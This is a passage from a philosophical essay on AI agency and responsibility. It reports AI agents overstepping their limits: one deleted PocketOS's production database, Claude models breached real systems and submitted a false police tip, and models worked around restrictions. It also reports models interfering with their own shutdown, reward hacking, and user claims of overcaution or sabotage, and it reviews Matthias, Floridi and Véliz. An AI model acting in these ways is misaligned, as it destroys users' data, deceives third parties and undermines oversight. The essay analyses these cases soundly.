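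Another complaint was that the main finding is trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes. That seems wrong, at least for the scoring in the table, where more mistakes alone would lower error-incoherence. If an agent's success rate on a task falls from 90 to 60 per cent, its error-incoherence on that task falls from 0.9 to 0.6. A rise on longer tasks therefore needs another explanation.

A later, shorter critique proposed that long runs may end in more varied answers because of the question, whatever model is answering it. Perhaps only one or two answers to a given question can be defended briefly, while a long and plausible argument can be found for almost any answer. Comparing long and short runs on the same question does not rule this out. The correlation would still be real and useful for predicting failures, but it would show less about the models themselves.

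The forecast about advanced AI has weaker support. Bias in these experiments often reflects a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal, as when a small model always gets the same chemistry question wrong. The measure also requires a known right answer, which is rarely available when the concern is hidden goals. And a system that behaved well during tests but badly afterwards would have a low measured error.

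### Consistent mistakes and chosen ones

Even if the forecast is right, bias does not amount to choice. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees always reads too high on cold days, so its error-incoherence is 0, but it has not chosen anything. Variance does not rule out choice either, since randomness can be part of a choice.

Claude Mythos 5's behaviour varied across 43 runs of a cybersecurity challenge set by the UK AI Security Institute. In nine runs, it took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If each of those runs counts as 0 and each of the others as 1, the error is 0.21 and the error-incoherence is 0.79. A cashier who stole from the till on nine days out of 43 would get the same score, but her employer would not conclude that the thefts were accidents.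 Whether anything like a decision took place in those nine runs depends on what happened within each of them.

A steady bias can also result from someone else's choice. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Pietro Schirano complained that Claude models tried to "sabotage" machine-learning research at every stage. Anthropic's Edwin Wee Arbus replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when the model is in use, but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. Consistently poor work on one kind of task could mean that the model is working against the user, is too cautious, or lacks a skill that its maker decided to limit. Only the first would be sabotage by the model, and the last would involve a decision by people at the company.

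### Moving the coin

An investigator learns more from repeated runs if she changes something between them. The standard example is a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

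The experiment made it easy to distinguish incompetence from the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. An incompetent agent would have fallen into pits or run into enemies. This one still played skilfully, but to reach the right-hand end, which during training had always earned the same reward as getting the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but does not pursue the goal its designers intended.

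The CoinRun designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, which is what they wanted, so its failure is a different problem from rewarding the wrong thing. In the earlier example of the coding agent that recognised its tests, the reward failed to match the company's purpose. Hägele and colleagues divide bias along these lines, into the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. They think the second kind was negligible in their own tasks, but worry that it could dominate where training objectives are badly specified, since a more capable model would pursue the bad objective more accurately.

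"Goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour, which doesn't show that the agent made a choice. The agent might have represented the coin and the end of the level as alternatives and preferred the end. It seems more likely that it had learned to keep going right and deal with whatever was in the way, without representing the coin as something it could pursue instead. Either would send it past the coin. Researchers would need to test more variations to tell the two apart, such as a level where going right leads away from the end.

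The student could use the same approach. If she shortens the path to fit on one line of the file listing and the agent then deletes the right folder, it had probably misread the path. If it still deletes the wrong one, she can keep the "disk full" message but add a note that "thesis" is her only copy. If the message merely triggered a reflex, the note would make no difference. An agent that weighed the options might ask her first, and if it didn't, she could give it a stronger reason or offer another way to free as much space. If the agent responds regularly to changes like these, that is evidence that the considerations work as reasons, which the four-part test requires.

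It isn't proof, because learned rules could produce the right response to every variation she thinks of. A rule such as "do not delete a folder described as the only copy" would pass the test with the note. It would be less likely to pass if she wrote that her laptop had been stolen, that her backup drive was in the same bag, and that she was now working from this disk. The more varied the situations an agent handles sensibly, the more rules a sceptic has to suppose, and the simpler it is to explain its behaviour by its reasons. List and Keshet would disagree about how far that goes towards a real choice.

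### When the instructions are unclear

Changing an agent's instructions can overturn a dramatic interpretation of its behaviour. In earlier experiments, some models had interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down while they were working through a set of problems, which looked like self-protection. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda re-examined the case in 2025 and found that the models had conflicting instructions to finish the task and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models complied. An agent that valued its own survival would presumably have had the same reason to resist under either wording, so the change suggests that the models had been trying to finish the task.

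The original behaviour could still have been a choice rather than a malfunction, since the models may have compared finishing with stopping and settled on finishing. The new evidence makes self-preservation a less likely reason for the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the models weighed anything at all.

Some bad results in safety tests may come from a model's wrong guess about what the testers want. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which the agents came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in ordinary use. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose improved its performance substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose made it worse.

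Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned in 2025 against reading intent into anecdotes about AI "scheming". They compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic observers made too much of striking episodes. In a well-known story from that period, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have coined a name for the swan, or she may have signed about the water and then about the bird. To find out, researchers would need to know how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense, which an anecdote leaves out.

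AI anecdotes have the same weakness. When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it answered differently on nearly every run. Anyone could present one of those answers as the model's attitude to being switched off. Simulations are better evidence than a single conversation because researchers can repeat and vary them. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes simulations in which a model "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions", for example by protecting another model. The claim about "motivation" still needs the kind of testing that Rajamanoharan and Nanda applied to the shutdown case.

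### Nine seconds at PocketOS

People usually see a failure only once, without repeated trials or controlled variation. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, along with backups stored in the same place. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a first-hand account that the founder, Jeremy Crane, posted as lifeof_jer.

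The agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system programmers use for testing, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The disruption lasted 30 hours. At first, the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old, according to *AI Agent Deletes Startup's Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says*, but he later got the data back.

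*PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* summarises Crane's explanation that the agent found a mismatch in login details and dealt with it by deleting a storage volume, using access the company hadn't realised it had. The report advises caution about the details because some come from the chatbot's own account.

"Rogue" suggests an agent that turned against its owner, and nothing in this sequence requires that. If the summary is right, the agent deleted the volume to fix the mismatch, so the deletion was probably closer to an action than to a slip like the unlucky draw. But the agent's behaviour during those nine seconds doesn't show whether it also decided to destroy the company's data. It may have taken the volume for a disposable part of the test environment. In that case, it chose to delete a volume and, in doing so, deleted the customers' records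 by mistake, just as Davidson's man chose to empty his cup but not to spill his coffee. Or it may have represented the risk to the records and given it too little weight, which would make the loss part of what it chose.

An investigator with a copy of the system could test this by clearly labelling the volume as the live database and running the task many times. If the agent then left the volume alone, that would suggest the original deletion was a mistake. If it still deleted the volume to fix the mismatch, a mistake would be a poor explanation, though the deletion could still have been a reflex.

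### A false tip and a locked door

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed cases in which its models had done things on real websites that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms and accessing data behind a fee or other restriction. It describes the real-world impact as minimal.

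In the case that attracted most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in a police tip form. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the site gave no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found that their system had marked the tip as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

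A person who sent that message would almost certainly be lying. Anthropic thinks Claude was apparently only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though it warned that this "may change with further analysis". The task gives this reading some support, since it called for invented examples and deceiving the police would not have advanced it. The empty contact fields don't help much either way, because a hoaxer and a model with no personal details to enter would both leave them blank.

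Changing the task would give better evidence. If Claude stopped submitting such forms when told in its instructions that a real person would read them, the false tip would look like a misunderstanding of the setting. If it carried on, it might still not be trying to deceive anyone, but the prospect of someone being deceived would evidently have little influence on its behaviour. Neither result would show what it had internally represented on the night of 18 July.

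Anthropic describes most of its cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This pattern differs from the false tip. An agent that finds another way around an obstacle to the same result is flexible in the way that made the CoinRun agent look competent. This flexibility is fairly good evidence that something in the system keeps it directed at finishing the task. It is weaker evidence that the agent chose to break a rule, because the agent might have registered the fee only as a technical obstacle, like a page that fails to load. Similarly, a person who climbs through a window after finding the door locked may believe he has forgotten his own key, or may know that the house belongs to someone else.

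Several more serious incidents raised a similar problem about belief. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said the cause was "not a model deciding to break out", since the model believed what it had been told.

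That is a reasonable account of how the tests went wrong, but a model may not keep treating what it was told as true, especially if it later finds signs that the systems are real. A false belief would also excuse only part of what happened. The model might have attacked real companies by mistake but still have chosen to attack the targets in front of it. The test in which Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs is harder to explain this way, because the testers had deliberately left internet access on.

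### What does a confession prove?

When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself, it wrote what he called a confession. It listed the safety rules it had broken, quoted one against guessing, and added, "That's exactly what I did." Its reply seems to explain what went on inside the agent, and probably did much to make the story famous.

The list of broken rules could be accurate. If the rules and the log of commands were both in the text the model was processing, it could compare them, and so could anyone else who had them. The comparison would establish that the agent broke a rule, and so failed by that rule's standard, but not that it had considered the rule before it deleted the volume.

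"I guessed" is a claim about the process, and the confession is much weaker evidence for that. Detectives take a confession more seriously if it includes something only the culprit could know. An investigator could apply the same check by giving the log to a second model that had no part in the deletion, telling it that it had run the commands, and asking why. If the second model also confessed to guessing, she would learn nothing about the first model from the words "I guessed" that she couldn't have learned from the log.

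The original model may have one advantage, because a language model continuing a text can draw on the activations it computed for the earlier parts. Some trace of what led to the command could therefore, in principle, reach the explanation. But a model can also give a fluent and false account of its own workings, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it claimed to have carried the one. The wording of the question also matters, because someone who asks "Why did you do that?" after a disaster implies that an agent acted for a reason, and an apology is the natural continuation.

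A human confession is also credible partly because confessing is risky. People seldom confess falsely to things that could lose them a job or send them to prison, although some do under pressure. The agent faced no comparable risk in admitting that it had guessed, and a model trained on human approval may well have learned that users prefer apologies to excuses. Schirano complained that Claude would admit a "mistake" without explaining it.

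A confession can still be a useful hypothesis. If the agent deleted the volume because it had guessed at the contents, telling it the contents beforehand should usually prevent the deletion. An investigator could run the task thirty times with the contents stated and thirty times without, on a copy where nothing of value could be lost. If the agent deleted the volume just as often in both sets, she would have good reason to reject its explanation.

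## Does responsibility require a decision?

We may never know whether the PocketOS agent decided to destroy the company's data. If an employee had deleted it, the answer might have mattered less, because people blame one another every day for things nobody decided to do, such as missing an appointment or leaving the gas on. If that blame is fair, responsibility doesn't always require a decision. The remaining questions are what it does require and whether a trained network has it.

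### Blame without a choice

Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, retells a case from the philosopher George Sher. A mother, Alessandra, collects her children from school on a hot day and leaves the dog in the car because the errand is usually quick. Inside, she has to deal with problems involving her children, and she forgets the dog. A few hours later it is unconscious. Alessandra never compared going back to the car with staying inside, so by the four-part test she didn't choose to leave the dog there all that time, but most people would still blame her.

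Angela Smith, a critic of Shoemaker, gives the milder example of forgetting a close friend's birthday and realising only some days later. She had not decided to ignore it, but she thought she owed her friend an apology.

Sher uses cases like Alessandra's against what he calls the searchlight view, on which people are responsible only for what they are aware of doing. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Who Knew* describes two more of his examples. Joliet hears noises downstairs, panics and shoots her son, thinking he is a burglar. Julian, a ferry pilot, steers onto rocks marked on his chart while thinking about his girlfriend. As the review points out, such cases show only that if the searchlight view is true, many ordinary judgements are wrong. Someone could keep the view and give up those judgements, as some philosophers have.

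### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

The drunken captain in Hart's example may have been unable to decide anything when his ship sank. But he had chosen to drink, and he presumably knew that drinking impairs judgment. Blaming him for the wreck because of that earlier choice is called tracing.

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen think that all blame for unwitting wrongs has to work like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates their argument with John, who works at a fitness centre. He presses what he takes to be a light switch, which starts a treadmill, and Mary falls off it and breaks her arm. In outline, the argument runs:

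1. John is to blame for what he did in ignorance only if he is to blame for his ignorance.
2. People can't choose their beliefs at will, so he is to blame for his ignorance only if he is to blame for something he did or failed to do that caused it, such as throwing away the operating booklet unread.
3. He is to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he knew at the time that it was wrong. If he didn't know, he is to blame only if that ignorance was also his fault, and the search for a cause begins again.
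4. The search can end only at something he did while consciously believing that, all things considered, he shouldn't do it.

On this account, a lapse is blameworthy only if it began with a decision the person made against their own better judgement. Zimmerman suspects that few unwitting wrongs begin with such a decision, and Rosen thinks we can hardly ever tell whether one did. Most everyday blame would then be unjustified. Alessandra expected to be back in minutes, so she may never have done anything she believed to be wrong. Smith presumably never decided not to write down the birthday.

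The argument also covers moral ignorance. If John had grown up in a society that taught him men may hurt women who threaten their pride, and had knocked Mary over on purpose, he would still be blameless unless he had once knowingly refused to question that belief. This conclusion is hard to accept because it excuses people for never doubting themselves. William FitzPatrick gives the example of Mr Potter, a businessman who thinks his ruthless dealings are aggressive but permissible. His arrogance and lack of curiosity keep him from learning that he is wrong, and they seem to make him worse.

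Some philosophers still tie responsibility to awareness but require less of it. A babysitter who knows about a child's allergy, but isn't thinking about it when she serves lunch, still has the knowledge in some sense. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless argue that it can be enough for a person to have been aware that she risked forgetting. On their view, Alessandra might be blameworthy if she knew how easily she gets distracted, even if she never decided against her better judgement. The original argument was so demanding because it required such a decision.

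### The ability to do better

H. L. A. Hart didn't think that blame for carelessness required an earlier choice. Suppose a workman throws rubble from a roof into a busy street without looking. Hart would hold him at fault if a reasonable person would have looked first and this man had the physical and mental ability to do so, even if the danger never crossed his mind. Joseph Raz developed the related idea that when we fail at something we can each reliably do, such as carrying a cup across a room, the failure is ours although we didn't choose it.

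This explains why we would judge Alessandra differently from a man with dementia who left his dog in a hot car. Both fall short of the same standard, but she could have met it. She presumably remembers the dog on most days, and she knows what heat does to animals.

Alessandra is generally able to remember her dog, but it is unclear what she could have done to remember it while she was talking to the teachers. She couldn't try to recall something without knowing that there was something to recall. Neil Levy argues that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could have reached by reasoning from their beliefs at the time. Sher still wants to blame Alessandra, but he finds it unhelpful to say that she should have been aware of the dog, because that only identifies another standard she unwittingly failed to meet.

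Defenders of Hart can reply that someone can have an ability without succeeding every time. A good pianist who hits a wrong note could have hit the right one, and we can say so without identifying a moment when she might have prevented the slip. This seems right about her ability, but it is less clear that having the ability makes the slip her fault rather than her bad luck.

### What a lapse says about someone

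According to Smith, what people notice and remember depends partly on what they judge important, so forgetting a friend's birthday can show how much the friend matters to the person who forgot. Someone who asks "How could you forget?" is asking for more than a cause, unlike someone who asks "Why are you so short?"

On Sher's account, a person is responsible for a wrong she didn't recognise if she had evidence that it was wrong, her failure to recognise this fell below an applicable standard, and the failure came from the attitudes, dispositions and traits that make her who she is. The failure doesn't have to reflect a judgement. Sher holds Joliet responsible for shooting her son because her tendency to panic is part of her. King (2022) also notes in *Responsibility and Consciousness* that what people do without reflection can reveal more about them than their careful actions.

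But memory can fail people who care a great deal. In *Dr David Diamond Remarks*, Diamond draws on two decades of research into why parents forget children in cars. He classes this as a failure of prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later, and compares it to leaving a coffee cup on the roof of a car. A parent plans to stop at the daycare centre, sets off on a familiar drive, and goes into "autopilot". Concluding that the child didn't matter to the parent would be cruel and probably false. The law professor Erika Breitfeld distinguishes these parents from those who knowingly take a risk, and argues that parents who forget should not be criminally responsible.

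Sher could answer that the lapse still came from the parent's own psychology. But nearly everyone drives partly from habit, so we learn little about this parent in particular from the lapse.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece raises a broader worry that people who call Julian responsible may mean different things. They may mean that he should lose his licence, or that the accident should change how his friends see him. Similarly, a parent may feel that he must answer for the death, and others may agree, without anyone thinking that he deserves punishment.

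Hart, Smith and Sher all hold, then, that a person can be responsible for something she did not decide on, but only if she is capable of grasping the standard and meeting it. Hart says so directly. Smith thinks we can ask for a justification only from someone who responds to reasons. Sher limits the standard to what the person could have recognised, because moral demands are addressed to her as someone who can respond to them. Tracing does require a decision, made before the harm, and whoever made it must also have understood that it was wrong.

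### Could a network have met the standard?

If the student's agent deleted her thesis through an unlucky draw, it would have deleted the right folder on almost any other run. Hart's question about whether the workman could have done better then seems to have a clearer answer for the agent than for most people, because we can rerun the agent but not Alessandra's afternoon. The unlucky draw is also the case that looks least like a decision. If the agent misreads the path whenever the path breaks across two lines, we have less reason to say that it could have got this request right, although it may handle shorter paths well.

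A success rate isn't enough, though, because a die that lands on six could have landed on five without having any ability to do better. That ability involves responding to the standard itself, and there is some evidence that language models have it. The models that had interfered with their own shutdown complied once their instructions made clear that allowing it came first. A model can also apply a rule to a new situation. *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article for the Fordham Law Review, cites a set of legal tests in which GPT-4, by now an old model, applied rules to facts correctly 82 per cent of the time but recalled the rules correctly only 59 per cent of the time.

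The case for saying that a network has the capacity is that it often meets the standard, and people can correct it when it doesn't. Both are also true of a spam filter, which usually sorts email correctly and whose makers can correct it by retraining it. To distinguish a language model from a spam filter, we have to look at the kind of correction it allows. A user can tell it that "thesis" is her only copy, and this may change what it does without anyone changing its parameters.

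But that correction may not last. Someone who learns that she forgets birthdays can start keeping a calendar. An AI agent that promises to be more careful will usually start the next session with the same parameters and no record of the promise, unless the product saves notes between sessions. It may be able to meet the standard today but have little ability to keep itself reliable, which is part of what we expect from forgetful people.

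*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) objects on different grounds, arguing that even if robots had every capacity that moral agency requires, their history would deprive them of the autonomy they need to be responsible. The paper relies on Alfred Mele's view that how someone came to have her values can matter to her autonomy, as when another person has implanted them. Developers do shape a model's behaviour deliberately. But parents and schools also shape children who cannot yet evaluate what they are learning, so the objection is incomplete without an explanation of why training would undermine autonomy more than upbringing does.

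### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that a system that feels nothing can't grasp a moral standard, however well it behaves. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz considers algorithms functional zombies, at least in some tasks. They can harm and benefit people as we do, but they have no experiences.

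Véliz's argument starts from what it takes to act for a moral reason. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that the woman's pain was its reason for moving. Or suppose a robot sees a man struggling with his shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says his struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason. The robot has no desire to relieve his arms and no idea what aching arms feel like. An algorithm's values would be at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. Since an algorithm can't care about anything, she argues, it can't value anything or act for moral reasons, and so it can't be morally responsible.

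The argument does not require people to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because she knows enough about suffering to imagine it. Véliz also admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, any more than she can prove it of rocks, but she puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they do feel.

A functionalist would say that anything that behaves like a moral agent in the right range of situations is one. Véliz replies that algorithms follow proxies. A programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, but vaccinating a child can make the child cry, and adding an exception for vaccination would not cover the next case. This is a strong objection to systems that follow a list of rules, but a weaker one to language models, which can handle the vaccination case without anyone having written the exception. Still, the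 rewards used in training are also proxies, as shown by the coding agent that learned to recognise its tests.

Her other reply, which she considers more important, is that if we attribute moral agency to algorithms, the people who build and use them will escape blame and become reckless. This is a good reason to be careful about what we say in public and in court. But it can't show that algorithms lack moral agency, since a claim can be true and still have bad consequences. Blaming one party also doesn't always excuse another, since two burglars can both be fully to blame for the same burglary.

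That leaves the claim about feeling, the strongest part of the argument, which seems to apply to some standards more than others. An agent could follow "delete only the folder she named" without knowing what it is like to lose a year's work. It would be much harder to explain how it could leave her other folders alone for her sake. If Véliz is right, a network might have enough capacity for us to say that it should have done better, as we say of a chess player who missed a winning move, but not enough for moral blame.

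### Accountable but not responsible

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders tried to define agency without referring to feelings or mental states. By their three criteria, an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can adapt the rules by which it changes. Whether something meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider.

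They illustrate this with Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built from matchboxes in the early 1960s to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 positions has its own box, which holds coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator chooses each move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes a bead for each move it made. If a box holds six beads and two are red, the chance of the red move is one in three, and after a loss with red it falls to one in five. After a good result the operator adds beads instead, and after enough games Menace stops losing.

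Someone who watches only one game can't see Menace learn, so at that level it isn't adaptive. Over a tournament its play improves, and at that level it counts as an agent. But someone who can see inside the boxes finds only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so at that level it isn't an agent.

For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is a moral agent if it can do good or evil. They separate accountability from responsibility. As Véliz reports, an agent is accountable for a good or evil action if it is the source of it, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. Oedipus was the source of his father's death, although he didn't know whom he was killing. A rescue dog can save a life while thinking it is playing a game. "Accountable" means much less here than it did for Watson, since it implies no blame.

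An agent's moral quality then depends on a threshold. Observers choose a function T of the features they can see and set a tolerance, and the agent is good as long as

T(observed features) ≤ tolerance

For an email filter, T might be the share of messages it puts in the wrong folder. For the student's agent, it could be the share of requests on which it deletes the wrong files. If that share is 3 per cent and people will tolerate only 1 per cent, the agent fails, whatever went on inside it. People can monitor and modify such an agent, disconnect it from other systems, or delete it without keeping a copy, instead of blaming it. Antivirus programs already treat infected files similarly.

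The approach suits opaque systems because it relies only on what people can observe. But it has an odd result, similar to the one List's view faces. If researchers could see how a network adapts, the network might no longer be an agent at their level of abstraction, although a user with no access to the code could still treat it as one. Floridi and Sanders can reply that different levels suit different purposes. That is a sensible way to choose a description, but people who ask whether a system is answerable for what it did usually want an answer that doesn't change when someone learns how the system works.

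### Responsibility without fault

*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) extended this approach to harms that many agents cause together, though none of them did anything wrong individually. The student's misreading could be an example. One programmer made long file paths break across two lines, another let the agent delete files without asking, and the student chose a folder name very similar to another. Each of these choices was harmless by itself. If Alice and Bob intend different things and their actions together cause a disaster, it doesn't follow that either of them intended the disaster. If we judge responsibility only by intentions, we will therefore find nobody responsible.

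Floridi models his solution on how training works backwards from a neural network's error to the parameters behind it. He proposes that people identify the harm, find every agent that contributed to it, treat each of them as fully responsible by default, correct the outcome, and repeat this until the result is acceptable. An agent can escape responsibility by showing that it wasn't involved. The comparison is loose, because training adjusts each parameter according to how much it contributed to the error.

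Two Dutch cases illustrate the proposal. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court held all three cyclists responsible when a third joined a pair, because any of them could easily have corrected the violation. In a 1931 case, the rule was that no more than three boats could moor side by side on a river. When a fourth tied up, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

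Floridi accepts that holding people responsible when they intended nothing wrong is sometimes tragic and unfair. He defends the other cases because everyone knows the rule in advance, so they can restrain themselves and one another, and because the purpose is to prevent harm, not to punish. He also recognizes that people may become too cautious, like a cyclist who never rides beside anyone in case a third cyclist joins them.

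The Dutch cases involve more fault than the name suggests. The court treated the cyclists and the boats differently because of what each could have done about the situation, which is close to Hart's question about the workman. Floridi's method also works through rules, incentives and social pressure, which affect people and companies. He includes artificial agents in the network if they can regulate their own behaviour and learn, but it is hard to see how they could share responsibility except by being corrected.

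### Is this only maintenance?

Many critics will say that "holding an artificial agent accountable" just means repairing it. Floridi and Sanders nearly concede this. They agree that scolding software would be ridiculous, and they compare re-engineering an artificial agent to building higher banks along a river that floods. But people can raise a river's banks without calling the river a moral agent. Véliz adds that a tornado also operates without human help. In her view, identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a fit target for praise or blame.

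Floridi and Sanders argue that moral correction is possible without blame, since parents correct small children long before the children are responsible for what they do. The comparison only partly fits AI systems. Parents do this largely so that the children will one day take responsibility themselves, while the people who repair an AI agent that manages files usually just want it to stop deleting the wrong ones.

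Brey (2014) proposes a way to discuss the moral importance of technology without treating artefacts as moral agents, and this seems to keep most of what is useful. An engineer can ask which part of a system led to the harm and how to change it, and a badly designed delete command can be a morally serious matter even if the command isn't accountable for anything. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour. Floridi and Sanders's definition does not support that conclusion, because a program that is accountable only as the source of a harm does not reduce its designer's responsibility.

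### Punishing a machine

Blame among people often leads to sanctions, and sanctions seem to require someone who can feel them. In 2007, Robert Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be held responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime for a soldier. He thought that holding the machine responsible would require us to be able to punish it, and that we couldn't punish something that can't suffer. If engineers built a weapon that could suffer, the moral advantage of sending it to war in place of a person would largely disappear.

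Véliz agrees that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", since losing freedom punishes only those who value it. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* similarly treats praise and reward as rational only towards beings that can feel such things as pride and shame.

Developers can make a behaviour rarer by giving it a low reward in training. This serves one purpose of punishment, which is to prevent the same thing from happening again. But training changes the parameters directly, much as the operator of Menace removes a bead from a matchbox, and nobody thinks that this punishes the matchbox. A threat of prison, by contrast, works only if the thief understands it, fears it and changes his plans.

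Companies complicate Sparrow's argument because they have no feelings either, yet courts fine them. But a fine takes money from the company, and the people affected by the loss can respond by running it differently. An AI agent currently has no money of its own, so its owner would pay the fine. Sparrow's argument therefore may not rule out every sanction against something without feelings, but a sanction must take something away, and the loss must matter to someone.

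### Legal duties for AI agents

*Law-Following AI* avoids this problem by separating duties from punishment. It proposes that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", a term it introduces for anything that can act in its own right and has legal duties. Legal actors would not have to be legal persons, because the law can assign rights and duties separately. It protects small children and comatose patients without holding them to the same duties as competent adults. An AI agent could instead have duties but no rights.

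The proposal is mainly about future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Its condition for an agent to owe a duty is that the agent's behaviour responds to legal reasoning. We blame the person who commits a stabbing, not the knife. But if the knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

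*Law-Following AI* warns of "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and obey the law only when this serves the users' interests. Such an agent is like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit only because being stopped would be bad for business. A law-following agent would refuse an illegal order even if nobody was likely to find out.

Courts could enforce these duties by imposing fines or damages on people who build or use henchmen. In government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits, anyone who wanted to deploy an agent might first have to show that it follows the law. Neither approach would require the agent to suffer or feel ashamed.

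This invites the complaint that critics make about Floridi and Sanders. Some table saws have a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin. If a government required manufacturers to fit one, the duty would belong to the manufacturers, and it would be strange to say that the saw had a duty to stop. An AI agent's legal duty may likewise be just a design requirement for its developer.

Unlike the maker of a saw, who can specify in advance what should trigger the brake, the developer of an AI agent cannot list every way of breaking the law with a computer. The agent therefore has to work out whether a particular payment would be a bribe, or whether it may delete a particular record. If the duty is stated as the agent's own, the developer knows what the agent must be able to work out. This is useful even if, as Véliz thinks, no algorithm can be morally responsible, because the proposal requires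 only that the agent can recognise a legal standard and keep to it.

In the student's case, the duty might be not to destroy a user's work without permission. If the agent could break that duty without any particular state of mind, it would have done so in all four versions of the story. Punishing the agent would achieve nothing, but it would be reasonable to make a company show how often the agent deletes the wrong folder before selling it to a public archive.

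## Does opacity excuse the people who build and use the system?

Suppose the company behind the student's agent has tested it and found that it deletes the wrong folder once in every thousand requests. Its engineers still can't tell which customer will lose a thesis, or explain a loss after it happens. They may feel that nobody can fairly blame them for something they could neither predict nor understand. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias turned this defence into a general argument about machines that learn.

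### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. The manufacturer tells the operator what a device will do, and she accepts responsibility for the results when she uses it within those limits. If a man burns down his house with a candle that worked normally, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. For a candle, the instructions are just common knowledge. The operator gains control of a device through its instructions because she can use them to predict what will happen.

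Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician did nothing wrong, so society bears the loss.

Matthias thinks learning machines will make such cases common. A lift learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. A robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the machine acquired the harmful behaviour later, in a place the programmer did not control. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

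1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do.
2. The people who make and operate a learning machine cannot predict or control its particular actions.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

Matthias thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so he concludes that it must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the same problem arises with today's AI agents, since neither users nor developers fully control what the agents do.

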